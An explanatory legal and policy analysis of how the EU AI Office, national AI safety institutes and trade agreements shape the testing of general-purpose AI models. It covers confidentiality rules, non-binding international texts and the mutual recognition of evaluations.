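The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on their safety incidents, including where these had affected the Union and how the companies had changed their practices. Civil society groups wanted the Commission to go further, because the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, which limits how many models the office could test.

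### A regulator among voluntary institutes

Governments already cooperate on testing through a network they set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

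In the first joint test, a 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1, mainly to see whether they would get comparable results. In a second exercise, members checked how well two models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. A third, in 2025, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity in AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The first two exercises used models whose weights the developers had published, so no institute had to share a company's secrets with another.

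The network completed its first best-practice guide in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. Members have found it harder to agree on disclosure. Earlier that year, the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed what information to share as an open question. The Canadian institute has since argued for as much transparency as possible, except on details such as test sets on biological or cyber weapons, which could help attackers or end up in training data.

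The Union and France can both be members because the network makes no binding rules. The AI Office represents the Union. France's member is INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, which the prime minister's defence and security secretariat helps to run. Only the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so INESIA cannot use the Act to make a developer hand over a model, but it can work on French national security. A binding agreement would make this double membership more difficult. France would need the Union's permission to promise another country how it would test commercial models, and its duty of sincere cooperation could restrict what it proposed even where competence was shared.

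The AI Office also differs from the British and American institutes in that it can punish the companies whose models it tests, whereas the institutes depend on the developers' agreement. The American government's framework for testing models' hacking abilities, finalised in August 2026, is voluntary too (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, says the institute will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

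Voluntary access can disappear quickly without anyone breaking a treaty. Leading laboratories had let Britain's AI Security Institute test models before release, but in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new ones until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Britain had lost and regained its access in less than three weeks.

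The Commission has more power over models that companies sell in Europe. A request from Washington would not excuse a company from an order under Article 92, though an American law might leave the company unable to obey both governments. A company has no duties under Article 55 for a model it keeps off the European market, so the Commission has much less power over a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic announced as available only to a set of American organisations.

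One advantage of voluntary testing is that a developer may show an institute a weakness that it would hesitate to show an authority able to fine it. Two voluntary testing institutes can also arrange joint work fairly easily. On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada announced that their institutes would share information on the most advanced models and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

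| Body | How it obtains a model | What it can share abroad |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | By agreement or by order | Public findings, and confidential ones only as Article 78 allows |
| British institute | By agreement with the developer | Generally what the developer and the British government permit |
| INESIA | By agreement, or by using a published model | What the developer permits, within French secrecy rules |

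Article 78 obliges everyone who applies the AI Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as public and national security interests. It lets the Commission and the member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries", but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality (Future of Life Institute, *Article 78*). Britain's institute and its American counterpart are not regulators, so on a plain reading the Commission could not use this provision to send them a confidential test report, even if both governments had signed such an arrangement.

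The article preserves existing rights to circulate warnings across borders, so the AI Office could probably alert the UK to a model's dangerous ability without revealing the company's secrets. A developer can also consent to disclosure. Without that consent, the Union would need a treaty naming the institutes entitled to receive confidential results. If those results included users' conversations, the treaty would also have to meet the Court of Justice's limits on transfers of personal data.

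### Whether a non-binding text escapes the limits

Governments could avoid much of the treaty procedure by agreeing on a text that creates no legal obligations. The Court of Justice considered such a text in Case C-660/13, *Council v Commission*.

Switzerland had promised, in a memorandum of understanding, to fund projects in the Union's newer member states. After Croatia joined in July 2013, the Commission negotiated an addendum that would add 45 million francs for Croatia. In October the Commission authorised its signature without asking the Council to approve the final text. Everyone accepted that the addendum was not binding, so the treaty procedure in Article 218 did not apply. The Commission relied on its general power to represent the Union abroad, and pointed out that the Council had already set the policy the addendum carried out.

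The Court annulled the Commission's decision in July 2016. Signing the text required weighing the Union's interests in its relations with Switzerland, a policy choice that the founding treaties give to the Council. The Commission therefore needed the Council's approval to sign as well as to negotiate. The Court kept the decision's effects in place until a new decision could replace it, so Croatia did not lose its money.

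In an older case, C-233/02, France challenged guidelines on regulatory cooperation that the Commission had agreed with American officials. The Court dismissed the challenge in 2004 because neither side had intended to be bound. But it warned that a text's lack of binding force was not enough to give the Commission power to adopt it.

A non-binding agreement on testing would therefore not need ratification or Parliament's consent, but the Council would still control policy. The governments' delay over Pax Silica shows how much that control can matter. The agreement also would not change Article 78, because only a binding treaty or an amendment to the AI Act could do that.

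Officials have more freedom in technical work. In November 2024 the Commission department that contains the AI Office signed an administrative arrangement on AI safety with Singapore's digital ministry, covering information exchange and joint testing. Nobody has defined exactly where such arrangements become policy. A guide to recording test results probably counts as technical, but a joint statement that both sides would keep untested models off their markets would almost certainly need the Council's approval.

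Technical detail is a better reason to use informal agreements than speed, which is the usual argument for them. The network took 20 months from its foundation to produce its first guide, which covers the settings in which a model runs, scoring criteria and common errors in test software. The network's members plan to deal with agents next. Diplomats would struggle to put such matters into a treaty, and parliaments would struggle even more to keep them up to date. An informal network can also keep the United States as a member while the US president rejects binding international rules.

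However, the British case shows that an informal promise offers little protection when a powerful government changes its mind. The European Parliament cannot veto informal texts, nor can it ask the Court for an opinion on them as it can on a planned treaty. An informal text may also acquire legal weight later. Article 55 requires protocols that reflect "the state of the art", and the AI Office could cite the network's guide as evidence of what that means. A company might then have to follow advice that no legislature had adopted, though it could still argue in court that another method was as good. This is a reason to publish the guides and consult on them, but it does not seem to justify turning every test protocol into a treaty.

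Uuk reports that the Union has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. That backing is only political. If the body gained binding powers over the testing of commercial models, Finland would probably need the Union's permission to join it, while Norway could decide for itself.

### Source-code clauses in digital trade agreements

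Promises the Union has made in trade agreements may also limit compulsory testing. Its digital trade agreement with Singapore, signed in May 2025, forbids either side from demanding the source code of the other side's software as a condition for importing, selling or using it. Source code is the human-readable text of a program. The clause is meant to stop governments from forcing companies to hand over their technology in return for market access.

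The federation of German consumer organisations warned in 2021 that clauses of this kind could obstruct independent audits of AI systems. The Singapore agreement addresses much of this objection. It preserves the right of regulators and bodies that assess products to see source code, before or after a sale, to check compliance with the law. They must protect the code against unauthorised disclosure. The AI Office could rely on this exception for an evaluation under Article 92.

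The Union's 2020 trade agreement with the United Kingdom has a narrower exception for regulators, which covers laws on the safety of users online. If Britain made testing compulsory and demanded source code from Mistral, a French developer, to check whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, online safety would be a weak justification, because the danger is mainly to people who never use the model. Britain would probably have to rely on the agreement's general or security exceptions and show that it needed the code.

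In practice, a testing agreement might not need access to source code. Testers can learn a great deal by questioning a model through an ordinary connection. A model's weights are also arguably not source code, since training produces them, whereas people or programs write source code. The Commission's rules on evaluations list the two separately. The clauses therefore leave room for most compulsory testing by a regulator. They leave less room for a treaty that obliges a company to give its code to a foreign institute with no regulatory role.

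### A model that need not face the same test twice

Suppose the Union and the United Kingdom want to agree that neither will retest a general-purpose model that the other has tested. Developers would save time and money, and the two sides' small groups of experts could test more models between them.

The AI Act has no compulsory official test, so the negotiators would first have to decide what the promise replaces. It could let a developer use British results to meet its own duty under Article 55. This would be easy to accept, because the article does not require the tester to be European. Alternatively, the AI Office could promise not to use Article 92 on a model that Britain had tested. That is a much larger concession, because the Office would give up its own investigation even if the British tests had missed something.

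The European Commission's *Article 39* allows assessment bodies from a country that has an agreement with the Union to do the work of European ones, if they meet equivalent requirements. This is of little help because it covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models, and even for high-risk systems the main requirements do not apply until December 2027. The recital behind the article is more useful to a negotiator. It refers to the Union's commitments on technical barriers to trade (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 39*) and calls for the Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements (Springlex).

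The agreement would probably rest on the Union's power over trade policy, which the Council used for the 1998 mutual recognition agreement with the United States. If the main aim were safety rather than easier trade, the single-market power behind the AI Act would be a better fit. Either basis would normally require a qualified majority in the Council and Parliament's consent. The choice still matters because the Court has found that the Council wrongly used the single-market power for a trade negotiation.

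Next, the Commission would have to obtain a mandate. Ministers would probably insist that the agreement be consistent with the AI Act and preserve the Commission's power to investigate. They would also ask what the EU would get in return. British testing is voluntary, so the UK could offer only to stop requesting tests that developers can already refuse. France might object that British results would have a legal status in the EU that results from its own institute, INESIA, did not.

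Confidentiality would cause the most difficulty. The AI Office cannot judge a test from its conclusion alone. It would need to know which version of the model the British institute had tested, with what tools and for how long, and it might want to see the prompts. The institute may have promised the developer not to share this information, and some of the prompts could be dangerous. A developer that expected a European regulator to read everything might also stop volunteering its models for testing. The simplest solution would be for the developer, rather than the institute, to send the report to the AI Office. Article 78 would protect the report, and the developer would know in advance what it was disclosing. The AI Office would still have to check that the developer had not left out the worst findings, for example by asking the institute to confirm that the report was complete.

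The AI Office could instead appoint the British institute as one of the independent experts who carry out evaluations on the European Commission's behalf. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider the expert's contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. The institute's testing agreements could therefore count against it, although they do not automatically disqualify it.

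Retesting also has a safety benefit that the agreement would lose. Suppose, for illustration, that each institute has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their errors are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If they use the same prompts and tools, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance that both miss it may stay close to 20%. Common methods make it easier for each side to trust the other's results, but they make a second test less useful. A sensible compromise would be to recognise each other's routine tests and let each institute use its own methods to test for the most serious risks.

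Medicines provide a precedent for limited recognition. The American and European authorities rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but the American regulator first assessed every member state's inspectorate, finishing in 2019. Each side can still inspect a factory itself. But factories change slowly, while a developer may replace a model within months or give it new tools that make it more dangerous, so recognition would have to end when the model changed substantially.

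The final clause would probably be weaker than the original idea. It might read: "Each Party shall take into account the other Party's evaluation of the same version of a model when it decides whether to evaluate that model. This does not limit its power to do so." A developer could use such a clause to ask for a shorter second test, but not to refuse the test altogether. If Britain wanted an exemption it could enforce, it would have to persuade the Council and Parliament to restrict Article 92, in the treaty or in the Act itself.
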